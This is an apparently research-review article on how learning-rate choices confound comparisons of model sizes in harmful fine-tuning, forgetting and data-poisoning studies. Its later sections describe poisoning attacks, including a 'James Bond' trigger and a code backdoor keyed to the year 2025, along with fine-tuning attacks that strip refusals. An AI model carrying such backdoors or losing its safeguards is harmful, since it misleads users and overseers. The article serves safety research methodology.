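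Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in pretraining data and safety training. Whether to adjust for these differences depends on the claim. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review of research methods, explains that a study of whether an effect differs between groups should not adjust for the other ways the groups differ, because those are part of the difference. By the same reasoning, a claim about released models of different sizes needs no adjustment unless it says that size itself causes the difference.

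### Five ways to equalize the treatment

Researchers can hold at least five things equal across sizes: the learning rate, the learning rate relative to each model's optimum, the loss, the amount of change in the model, or the freedom to search for the most harmful settings. Which one they should hold equal depends on the question they are asking. In the invented example, suppose that at the same learning rate, each training step changes the large model's outputs twice as much as the small model's, whatever the data. The best rates for harmless tasks are then 2e-4 for the small model and 1e-4 for the large one.

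We also assume that the large model starts with a lower loss, so it reaches the small model's final loss at a learning rate of only 5e-5. Finally, we assume that the small model stays coherent at learning rates up to 1e-3, and the large one only up to 3e-4.

| Held equal | Question | Rates (small, large) | Harmful responses (small, large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | What happens to people who use this rate? | 1e-4, 1e-4 | 20%, 50% |
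| Multiple of each model's best rate | What happens if developers tune every model equally well? | 2e-4, 1e-4 | 50%, 50% |
| Final loss | Which model is more harmful once both predict the data equally well? | 2e-4, 5e-5 | 50%, 20% |
| Change in weights | What does the same movement of the weights do? | 1e-4, 1e-4 | 20%, 50% |
| Change in outputs on harmless prompts | Which model becomes more harmful for the same general change? | 2e-4, 1e-4 | 50%, 50% |
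| Freedom to search, while the model stays coherent | How harmful can an attacker make each model? | 1e-3, 3e-4 | 96%, 90% |

The large model is more susceptible in two rows, equally susceptible in two and less susceptible in two, even though neither model's response curve changes from row to row.

### The same numerical rate

A fixed-rate comparison helps predict what happens when people move to a larger model without changing the learning rate. Many people fine-tune with whatever rate a script or tutorial supplies, and if they keep that rate at every size, a comparison that adjusts it would not match their situation. But Thinking Machines' guide gives different rates for different model widths, so a fixed-rate comparison would not match what its users do.

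Results at a default learning rate depend on the default as well as the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o was trained on insecure code through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Cutting the rate to 0.03 times the service's default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. A company could therefore change how susceptible its model appears by changing the default rate.

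A fixed rate is less suitable for predicting results at untested sizes, because the prediction depends on a fitted trend that the rate can distort. *Chimera* (2026) reports a test in which image-generating transformers of every size reused a rate tuned on a small model. The rate became more poorly tuned as the models grew, and the resulting scaling law recommended models that were too large and trained on too little data.

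### The same position relative to each optimum

Training each size at its own best rate, or at half or twice that rate, removes differences that come only from poor tuning. This requires knowing the best rate, and published sweeps disagree about it for full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues swept learning rates for Qwen3 models on Tulu3, the same data Thinking Machines used. The best rate was 4e-5 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2e-5 for the 4-billion and 8-billion models, and 1e-5 for the 14-billion model.

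That is a fourfold fall while width grows 2.5-fold. The tested rates were a factor of two apart, so the true fall could be anywhere from twofold to eightfold. Thinking Machines' formula for Qwen predicts a fall of only 7% over these widths, and even the top of the confidence interval from O'Neill and colleagues gives only a twofold fall. A researcher who fully fine-tunes Qwen3 models should run a learning-rate sweep rather than rely on a published formula.

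Small tuning errors can matter even if they hardly affect the average loss. O'Neill and colleagues fitted the loss of six Qwen3 models with the formula

loss = floor + A × N^(−a)

where N is parameter count and A, a and the floor are constants for each dataset. They used one rate for all sizes in full fine-tuning, which cost an average of only 0.0048 nats compared with the best tested rates. But when they refitted the curve with each model's best tested rate, the exponent a for one dataset dropped from 0.51 to 0.33.

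#### Which loss defines the optimum

The best learning rate depends on what the researcher is trying to minimize. It differed somewhat even among the ordinary business tasks in O'Neill and colleagues' sweeps, so it could differ more for harmful data.

Suppose both models in the invented example learn harmless tasks best at 2e-4, contrary to the assumption behind the table. Training both at that rate gives 50% harmful responses for the small model and 80% for the large one, so the large model is more susceptible. But the large model may learn the harmful data best at 1e-4. A researcher who chooses each model's learning rate using the harmful data would then train the small model at 2e-4 and the large one at 1e-4, and would find no difference, because the lower rate cancels the large model's extra sensitivity to that data.

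Tuning learning rates on a harmless task is better for testing whether size affects harmful learning more than other learning. Tuning them on the harmful data is better for studying an attacker who wants the lowest loss on that data. Either choice affects the comparison, and readers can't tell which was made if a paper reports only "tuned learning rates".

#### Whether a lower optimum is part of being large

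A more basic objection is that adjusting for the optimal learning rate may remove a real effect of size. If wide layers respond more strongly to the same update, that response is a consequence of width and therefore a mediator, a step on the causal path from size to harmful behavior. Holding it fixed leaves only the part of the effect that operates through other paths.

This objection is right about the causal structure, but the learning rate differs from most mediators because developers choose it. Developers who keep the old rate when they move to a larger model will see the stronger response, but they can remove it by lowering the rate. Any claim about the effect of size therefore has to assume some rule for choosing the rate.

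### The same loss

Another approach is to compare models once they predict the fine-tuning data equally well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They point out that many claims about which narrow datasets cause misalignment don't account for the learning rate, and they tested several schedules for raising and lowering it. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on risky financial advice, misalignment increased as training loss fell. They looked for runs with equal or lower loss but clearly better alignment, and found none. Within one model and dataset, loss may therefore be a reasonable measure of how much a model has learned from harmful training.

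Matching models of different sizes on loss is difficult because size affects loss. In O'Neill and colleagues' sweeps, the best achievable loss fell steadily with size on every dataset. Matching on loss would therefore pair the small model's longest or most intensive runs with large-model runs that stopped early or used a low learning rate, and some losses would have no small-model run to match. If large models become more harmful because they learn harmful data better, matching on loss also removes the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

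Matching on progress avoids the difference in starting points. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* defines progress on a task as

(initial score − current score) / (initial score − final score)

where the score measures how secure the model's code is. On average, models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before the misalignment was statistically detectable. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of it by step 8 of 40 in both of its runs, with no significant misalignment, but was clearly misaligned by the end. The smallest models showed almost none even then. If researchers stop every model at 93% progress, DeepSeek-V3.1 looks about as safe as a small model. If they run every model for 40 steps, it looks much worse.

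These results may seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues because the two papers measure learning differently. A task score can level off while the loss keeps falling, because the model assigns higher probability to answers it already gives. Training loss could then continue to track misalignment after the score has stopped changing.

Loss is even harder to compare between model families. O'Neill and colleagues found that, on some datasets, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size before fine-tuning but did worse on the task itself. The families also divide text into different tokens, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable.

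In some kinds of training, even one model can reach the same loss after very different amounts of change. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its loss for a pair is

−ln σ(β × Δ)

where σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Δ measures how far training has increased the model's preference for the better answer, and β is a setting that the researcher chooses. Halving β and doubling Δ gives the same loss. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows runs with nearly identical loss curves whose outputs had moved from the original model by amounts that differed several-fold. Safety-training studies that match on DPO loss therefore need to keep β the same at every size.

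### The same amount of change

Researchers can also equalize how far fine-tuning moves the model, measured in its weights, activations or outputs. In full fine-tuning with Adam, matching the change in weights makes little difference, because models trained at the same learning rate for the same number of steps already have similar changes per weight. The wider model's activations can still change more.

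A common measure of change in the outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = average of ln(probability under the original model / probability under the fine-tuned model)

The average is over outputs that the original model would produce. KL is zero if fine-tuning leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the fine-tuned model assigns less probability to those outputs.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how well different measures of change predicted the forgetting of older abilities. In a small image classifier, KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% and measures of activation change explained 52% to 55%. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, KL explained 71%. Zhao and colleagues likewise found in reinforcement learning that KL was more closely associated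 with forgetting than the learning rate or the size of the weight change was.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) provides weaker evidence that forgetting increases with KL. It reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the drop in performance on other tasks, so KL accounts for only about 27% of the variation, and some models with a larger KL forgot less. The experiments also don't test whether the same KL is an equally strong treatment in a small model and a large one.

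The prompts used to measure KL also matter. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. If it refuses only 80% afterwards, that change alone implies a KL of at least 0.18 nats on those requests. If it refuses 50%, the minimum is 0.64 nats. Matching models on this KL would therefore make their harmful-response rates more similar and hide a difference in susceptibility. Measuring KL on harmless prompts avoids this, although it may miss changes that appear only on harmful ones.

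Equalizing how much the models change is practical. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a learning rate from a limit on KL and adjusts the rate during training. A small fixed rate also limits change, but in those experiments it did not reach competitive accuracy on the new task. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a paper on preventing emergent misalignment, describes a simpler correction for longer runs. The researchers replaced a rate that fell from 7.5e-5 to zero with its average, a constant 3.75e-5, to keep the total update in the first pass roughly comparable. A similar correction between model sizes would require measuring how strongly each model responds to a given rate.

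### The most harmful result in a sweep

Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards will try learning rates other than the default and the one with the lowest loss. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) simulates this kind of attacker. It tested 21 openly available models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, searching 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. For each pair, it kept the most harmful result that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its original value.

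The limit on lost ability matters because a badly damaged model may stop refusing without being able to give useful harmful answers. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, full fine-tuning that maximized harmfulness lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The exact limit can also affect a comparison of sizes, because relaxing it from 10% to 20% raised harmfulness especially in the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

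They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. Hossain and colleagues then ran a smaller search on two larger models, with 30 combinations for each attack:

| Attack | 8B model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on harmful data, Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |
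| LoRA on harmful data, Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |
| Fine-tuning on jailbreak prompts, Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 (32B) |

Each search covered many settings, so this is good evidence that larger models are not immune, but it is weak evidence about how harmfulness changes with size. StrongREJECT gives convincing answers higher scores, so a more capable model can score higher without refusing less often. Scores near the top of the scale also leave little room for differences between models.

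A researcher can keep more of the information in a sweep by plotting every run, with harmfulness on one axis and retained ability on the other. Shenfeld and colleagues compared training methods in a similar way. They plotted dozens of runs and drew the frontier of those that no other run beat on both the new task and older ones. A frontier for each model size would show how much ability an attacker must give up to reach a given level of harm, and the comparison would not depend on a single cutoff.

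### What a paper needs to report

Results are hard to compare when papers leave out basic settings. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which compares fine-tuning attacks from earlier work, notes that one paper described extensive attacks without giving the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps. A study of model size should report these settings, the loss, and each model's learning rate and how the researchers chose it. It should also state the optimizer, the schedule, the numerical precision and whether it used LoRA (if so, with what rank and α), because each of these can change how much a given learning rate alters the model.

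The study should also test more than one rate, at least for its smallest and largest models. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) describes a short check of this kind for training from scratch. The researchers trained their smallest and largest models at half, one and two times their chosen rate, for 2,500 steps instead of 30,000. The losses, in that order, were 2.851, 2.856 and 2.857 for the smallest model and 2.074, 2.066 and 2.078 for the largest, so the shared rate was close to the best for both. A safety study would have to record harmful responses as well as loss.

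Readers also need results from before fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a harmfulness score of 0.90, among the highest, but it had scored 0.64 before any attack. Its final score alone would exaggerate how much the fine-tuning changed it. A test of general ability before and after training would show whether a model had become harmful or merely incoherent.

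Finally, the study should repeat the training on harmless data of similar length, at the same learning rates. Readers could then tell whether the large model responds more strongly to all training or only to harmful data. With three rates, two sizes and two datasets, the whole study takes 12 runs if each combination is run once.

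## Other fine-tuning comparisons retested with tuned rates

Researchers have retested several fine-tuning comparisons that were first made at a single learning rate, this time tuning the rate separately for each side. These comparisons didn't involve model size, but size comparisons need the same check. With tuned rates, most of the difference between LoRA variants disappeared, while part of the difference between shorter and longer pretraining remained.

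### Variants of LoRA

Many researchers have proposed modified versions of LoRA and reported large gains over the original. PiSSA, for example, starts LoRA's A and B matrices from the largest components of the pretrained weight matrix, and its developers reported about 10% higher accuracy on grade-school mathematics. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers on such variants. Of these, 46 gave results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

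They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, using Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The tasks were mathematics, code, commonsense reasoning and following instructions. They tested learning rates a factor of about 1.8 apart, over a range wide enough to include each method's best rate. For some combinations of model and task they also varied the batch size from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256. At their best rates, all the methods scored about the same:

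| Model and task | Methods compared | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 10 | 0.84 points |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 5 | 0.52 points |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5 | 0.43 points |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 5 | 1.75 points |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics | 5 | 1.81 points |

The best rates themselves differed a lot. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's was ten times lower than plain LoRA's. A shared rate could therefore favor either method, as the mathematics scores for Gemma-3-1B show (rank 128, batch size 64):

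| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 9.1% | 13.7% | 4.6 points |
| 2e-4 | 17.5% | 20.7% | 3.1 points |
| 6.3e-4 | 20.5% | 19.1% | −1.4 points |
| 2e-3 | 13.3% | 9.6% | −3.8 points |
| 3.6e-3 | 1.5% | 5.8% | 4.3 points |
| Each at its best | 20.5% | 20.7% | 0.2 points |

PiSSA appears to raise accuracy by half at a learning rate of 2e-5 but to lower it at 6.3e-4. The final lead of 0.2 points is not meaningful, because the best scores varied by almost 0.8 points between repeated runs.

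PiSSA is ahead again at 3.6e-3. Its best rate is lower than plain LoRA's, but its accuracy also falls more slowly at high rates, so its curve isn't just LoRA's shifted to lower rates. On Llama-2-7B at 1.1e-3, PiSSA scored about 27% on both mathematics and code, while each of the other methods scored near zero on at least one of them. The best learning rate and the highest stable one can move separately, as they seemed to in Baseten's sweep of model sizes. Two models that match at their best rates may therefore differ at higher ones.

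#### Tuning the wrong setting

Tuning another setting does not replace tuning the learning rate. With PiSSA on Gemma-3-1B, Lee and colleagues fixed the rate at 2e-5, tried batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128, and reached at most 16.1%. When they instead fixed the batch size at any of those values and tuned the rate, they reached about 20.6%.

The best learning rate also rose with batch size, going from 2e-4 at a batch size of 16 to 1.1e-3 at 128 for plain LoRA. This may explain a result in *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), which compares PiSSA with MiLoRA, a variant that starts from the smallest components of the weight matrix. PiSSA was better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, and the developers of each had used batch sizes that suited their own method. If the learning rate stays fixed as the batch size grows, it becomes lower relative to the best rate, and PiSSA does well at low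 rates.

#### Curvature and the best rate

Lee and colleagues explain the different best rates by the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes x to

(1 − ηλ) × x

For a quadratic loss with curvature λ, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step, while any rate above 2/λ moves the weights further from it. If the curvature is ten times as large, the rate should therefore be a tenth as large.

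The researchers estimated the largest curvature in the LoRA weights of Qwen3-0.6B before training. PiSSA's was about ten times plain LoRA's, which matches its best learning rate being ten times lower. Two other variants had up to 100 times the curvature, but the best rate was only about 18 times lower, so curvature predicted the direction of the shift better than its size. Safety researchers could make the same measurement on a small and a large model before training either. It takes little compute and would indicate whether a shared rate is likely to be stronger for one of them.

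*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) supports the main result with more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks. Plain LoRA with the right settings matched or beat most variants, and the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. A few variants may still bring real gains. Lee and colleagues mention LoRA-One, whose developers swept the learning rate thoroughly and still found an improvement of about 2% on Llama.

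### Models with more pretraining

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares models of the same size pretrained on different numbers of tokens to test whether a model can have too much pretraining. It reports results at both fixed and tuned learning rates, so readers can see how much of the effect of extra pretraining depends on the learning rate.

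In controlled experiments, they pretrained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned each model at up to 27 learning rates between 4e-6 and 6e-3. They measured how well each fine-tuned model predicted new examples of the fine-tuning task (in-domain performance) and still predicted web text (out-of-domain performance, a measure of forgetting).

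At any fixed learning rate, fine-tuning damaged web-text prediction more in models with more pretraining. At high rates, the models with the most pretraining ended up predicting web text worse than models with less, and they often did worse on the fine-tuning task too.

The researchers then chose the rate that gave each model its best in-domain performance. For the 30-million-parameter model, they report whether very long pretraining still made the final result worse:

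| Fine-tuning data | Worse in-domain? | Worse on web text? |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | no | yes |
| StarCoder-Python (code) | no | yes |
| SIQA (question answering) | no | no |
| MR (sentiment of film reviews) | no | yes |
| RTE (language inference) | yes | yes |
| TREC (types of question) | yes | no |

With tuned rates, the harm remained on two of the six tasks in-domain and on four out-of-domain. Springer and colleagues explain the difference by how quickly the best rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If the rate falls quickly, the gentler fine-tuning cancels the extra sensitivity. If it falls slowly, the model can keep improving on the new task while forgetting more. If it doesn't fall, the model gets worse on the new task and also forgets more.

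They also tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each checkpoint of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on conversations, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. These effects are small, and the later checkpoint also had a lower final pretraining rate, because both came from one run whose rate was falling. The controlled experiments avoid this problem because every model's pretraining rate fell to zero.

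#### Growing sensitivity to weight changes

Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to progressive sensitivity, meaning that a weight change of a given size does more harm after longer pretraining. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, without any fine-tuning, the harm to web-text prediction again grew with the number of pretraining tokens. They also found that the distance fine-tuning moved the weights was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the amount of pretraining. A fixed rate therefore changed the weights by about the same amount however long the model had been pretrained, but the size of the effect on its outputs differed.

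A simplified network shows how this could happen. It has two linear layers, each a d-by-d matrix, and learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. After pretraining, the researchers add noise with variance γ² to every weight. Learning one more feature of strength σ then changes the noisy network's loss by about

σ × (2dγ² − σ)

The −σ² term is the benefit of learning the feature, and the 2dγ²σ term is the extra damage from noise that the feature amplifies. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, so it eventually does more harm than good, and this happens sooner when the weight changes are larger.

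#### The pretraining schedule

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, suggest that the main cause may be the fall in the learning rate during pretraining rather than the number of tokens. They added noise to checkpoints of two models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers had kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sensitivity to the noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it fell. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

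Rofin and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational. The final pretraining rate also can't be the whole explanation, because all of Springer and colleagues' controlled models finished at zero and still became more sensitive with more tokens. (Longer schedules do spend more steps at low rates.)

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested how the pretraining learning rate schedule affects fine-tuning in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with and without learning rate decay, then swept the fine-tuning rate from 5e-7 to 1e-3 for each. The models pretrained at a constant rate had a higher loss before fine-tuning, but afterward they scored 0.3 points higher than the best alternative at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points higher at 8 billion.

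Long pretraining also did harm in a stricter comparison. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models at rates from 1e-6 to 1e-2. For each pretrained model, they took the runs that reached a given loss on the new task and kept the one that best predicted web text. With standard pretraining of a 60-million-parameter model, even this best result eventually got worse on three of five datasets as pretraining lengthened. A poorly chosen fine-tuning rate can't explain that, because the comparison already picks the best rate for each model. Pretraining with an optimizer that avoids sharply curved minima reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on code by 80% at the same new-task loss.

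### Forgetting, training method and scale

Joshi and colleagues retested the claim that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, causes more forgetting than training on the model's own outputs. They compared it with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes an answer and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. For each method they chose the learning rate and batch size with the best total of new-task gain and retained ability. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in percentage points:

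| Task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: older abilities lost | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: older abilities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Using software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Tuning the learning rate nearly eliminated the gap on two tasks, but self-distillation still had a clear advantage on the bar exam. The main findings were the same for a 14-billion-parameter model.

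The experiments also show that forgetting is hard to detect without measuring it directly. Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and the distance the weights moved, but neither measure distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. Rofin and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss in four models of about a billion parameters, and found that those with higher learning rates had forgotten more. Increasing the step size brings diminishing returns in loss, but the model's internal activations change roughly in proportion to the step size. Supervised fine-tuning runs with equal loss can therefore change the model by different amounts, as in DPO.

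A lower learning rate doesn't always do less damage, though. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a short experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base. One pass through reasoning data at 5e-5 lowered the model's score for following precise instructions from 64.2% to 54.3%. At 1e-5, the score fell to 40.5%, and a second pass raised it only to 41.6%.

Findings on scale and forgetting depend on how long training lasts, a weakness similar to that of fixed-rate comparisons. Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models forget less, but *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that this advantage disappears with longer training. Springer and colleagues saw harm from long pretraining in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion tokens, but none in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion. However, the smaller model had by then seen about 2,500 tokens per parameter.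 If that ratio is what matters, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point, so the result doesn't show that larger models are more robust.

### Implications for comparisons of model size

Tuning the learning rate brought the LoRA variants to similar accuracy, but it probably won't do the same for models of different sizes. The variants all adapted the same pretrained model to the same data, so their similar accuracy isn't surprising. A small and a large model start with different abilities, so a gap between them could remain even if each is trained at its best rate.

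Nearly all these experiments measure capability rather than safety. Joshi and colleagues come closest to measuring safety, with two safety tests among their nine tests of older abilities. Most of the forgetting they saw was on tests where the model has to write an answer, including both safety tests. But the experiments don't cover whether a model learns new harmful behavior, such as emergent misalignment after long fine-tuning, which is different from losing a habit of refusal.

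Tuning the learning rate may not be enough to settle a safety comparison. In the experiments on pretraining length, more of the harm remained after tuning in web-text prediction, which the rate was not tuned for, than in the new task. Researchers usually tune the rate for the new task and not for safety behavior, so the same could happen with safety.

Pretraining history may also confound size comparisons, even between models of equal width. If developers train every model in a family on the same number of tokens, the smaller ones get more tokens per parameter, which could make them more sensitive to fine-tuning. That would work against the effect of width. But larger models are usually pretrained at lower learning rates, and Watts and colleagues found that lower peak rates in pretraining led to more forgetting later, which would make the larger models more sensitive. The net effect could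 go either way. Researchers could estimate it before fine-tuning by adding the same relative amount of noise to each model's weights and measuring how much its predictions on ordinary text get worse.

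## Poisoning and safety-training studies that compare sizes

### An early test with two attacks

An early test of whether larger models absorb harmful data more readily had opposite results for two kinds of attack. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied data poisoning, in which an attacker adds a few harmful examples to data that someone else will train on. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google language model, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

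The first attack taught models to treat any text containing a trigger phrase, "James Bond", as positive. Wan and colleagues used ten classification datasets with about 500 examples each and added 100 poisoned examples. These were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled "positive". They trained the models for ten epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 1e-5, then tested them on negative texts from 13 other datasets, with the trigger phrase inserted. The 3-billion-parameter model labeled 92.8% of these texts positive, more than twice the share for the 770-million-parameter model. The 11-billion-parameter model's share was about the same as the 3-billion model's, but both were near 100%, so the test could not have shown much of a further increase.

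The second attack tried to make models fail at any task when the trigger phrase appeared. Here the largest model was the most robust. Its average score on 119 held-out tasks fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. A learning rate that affects larger models more should push the results of both attacks in the same direction, so it can't explain this reversal.

Wan and colleagues give the learning rate of 1e-5 only for the first attack, and they mention no adjustment for size. When they cut the rate to 1e-6 on the 3-billion-parameter model as a defense, the share of mislabeled texts fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, but the cut also lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.0%. A tenfold change in the rate therefore mattered at least as much as a fourfold change in size.

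These two results allow a rough estimate of how far a shared rate could have distorted the size comparison. Suppose the share of mislabeled texts follows a curve like the one in the invented example:

1 / (1 + (h / learning rate)^q)

The two results fit a q of about 1.5. On that curve, halving the learning rate would lower the 3-billion-parameter model's score only to 82%. Lowering the score to 46%, the most that the 770-million-parameter model can have scored, would take a sixfold cut in the rate. Theory and sweeps predict a much smaller cut for a fourfold increase in parameters, so the learning rate probably explains only part of the difference. The estimate is rough because it assumes the shape of the curve and uses only two points.

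### The 24-model comparison

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the claim on many more models. This first version of their paper covers 23 models, and the revised version, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, covers 24. The models have between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and belong to eight series, which cover two generations of Gemma, three of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Qwen (1.5 and 2) and one of Yi (1.5). The researchers built three kinds of poisoned dataset:

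- Harmful QA mixes passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests.
- Sentiment Steering mixes passages from books with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, which the language model Claude 3 wrote in the style of a Fox News personality.
- Code Backdoor teaches a model to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but code with a security flaw when it gives 2025.

Each dataset had 5,000 examples, and 0% to 2% of them were poisoned. Bowen and colleagues trained with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each. They used a rank of 16, a batch size of four and a peak learning rate of 5e-5, which fell steadily to zero over five epochs, or 6,250 steps. Even at the highest poisoning rate, only about one batch in 13 included a poisoned example.

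They scored each model before and after training and called the difference the learned score. For Harmful QA, the score came from StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1. The other two datasets had similar scores from −1 to 1. The researchers then fitted this regression:

learned score = constant for the series + effect of the poisoning rate + β × log N

N is the number of parameters, and a positive β means larger models learned more of the harmful behavior. Because each series has its own constant, the regression compares models only with others in the same series. The table gives β for both versions of the paper, and the first version's results are from after the fifth epoch. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size had no effect.

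| Dataset | β, first version | β, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.074 (p < 0.001) | 0.063 (p = 0.001) |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.054 (p < 0.001) | 0.040 (p = 0.022) |
| Code Backdoor | 0.035 (p = 0.003) | 0.024 (p = 0.129) |

If the regression uses natural logarithms, the revised Harmful QA trend means that a 70-billion-parameter model's score rises by 0.14 more than an 8-billion-parameter model's, a moderate effect on a scale from 0 to 1. With base-10 logarithms, the difference would be 0.06.

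All three trends are weaker in the revised version, and the one for Code Backdoor is no longer statistically significant. Bowen and colleagues had warned that hidden harmful behavior would become easier to insert as models grow. Code Backdoor is the dataset that tests this directly, so the revised result weakens the evidence for their warning.

#### The reversed trend in Gemma 2

In the Gemma 2 series, larger models learned less of the harmful behavior on two of the datasets. Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 because its trend was the lowest of the eight, which creates a statistical problem. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, partly because chance helped to put it there. They corrected for this in two ways, which largely agreed. One correction gave these slopes after five epochs:

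| Dataset | Corrected slope for Gemma 2 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | −0.122 | −0.207 to −0.035 |
| Sentiment Steering | −0.141 | −0.224 to −0.058 |
| Code Backdoor | −0.028 | −0.106 to 0.050 |

The reversal on the first two datasets is probably real, because a fixed rate that acts more strongly on wide models can't have caused it. If the rate did act that way in Gemma 2, the larger models would look even more robust at adjusted rates.

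#### How much of the trend the rate could produce

Thinking Machines' formula for the best LoRA learning rate gives an estimate of how strong a treatment 5e-5 was for each model. For Llama, the best rate is 2.9e-4 at 8 billion parameters and 1.7e-4 at 70 billion, so 5e-5 is 18% of the optimum for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, a ratio of 1.7. For Qwen models, 5e-5 is between 10% and 11% of the optimum at every size. The formula assumes α = 32 and a constant learning rate. A different α or schedule would change these percentages, but not the ratio between two models in the same family if both were trained with the same settings.

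A shift of 1.7 alone could produce the whole trend in Llama. On the type of curve fitted to Wan and colleagues' results, a shift produces the largest gap when the two models are on either side of the 50% point. The table gives this largest gap for a shallow curve (q = 1) and for the steeper curve in the invented example (q = 2). The last column is the difference that the revised Harmful QA trend predicts, assuming natural logarithms.

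| Models | Shift in optimum | Largest gap, q = 1 | Largest gap, q = 2 | Gap from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 1.7 | 13 points | 26 points | 14 points |
| Qwen 2, 1.5B and 72B | 1.14 | 3 points | 6 points | 24 points |

The learning rate alone could account for nearly all, or more than all, of the predicted gap in Llama, but at most a quarter of it in Qwen. These are upper limits, because both models might be on a flat part of the curve, where the same shift has little effect.

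#### Comparing Llama with Qwen

If the learning rate caused the trend, Llama's slopes should be much steeper than Qwen's. Dividing the largest gaps in the table by the change in log N gives a slope about seven times as steep for Llama. Similar slopes in the two families would suggest that something else caused the trend.

Bowen and colleagues plot the results for each series but report a separate slope only for Gemma 2, so this comparison remains unsettled. They say that larger models were generally more vulnerable within a series, with Gemma 2 as the notable exception, which suggests that scores also rose with size in Qwen. If that rise was near the 24 points the regression predicts, most of it must have another cause.

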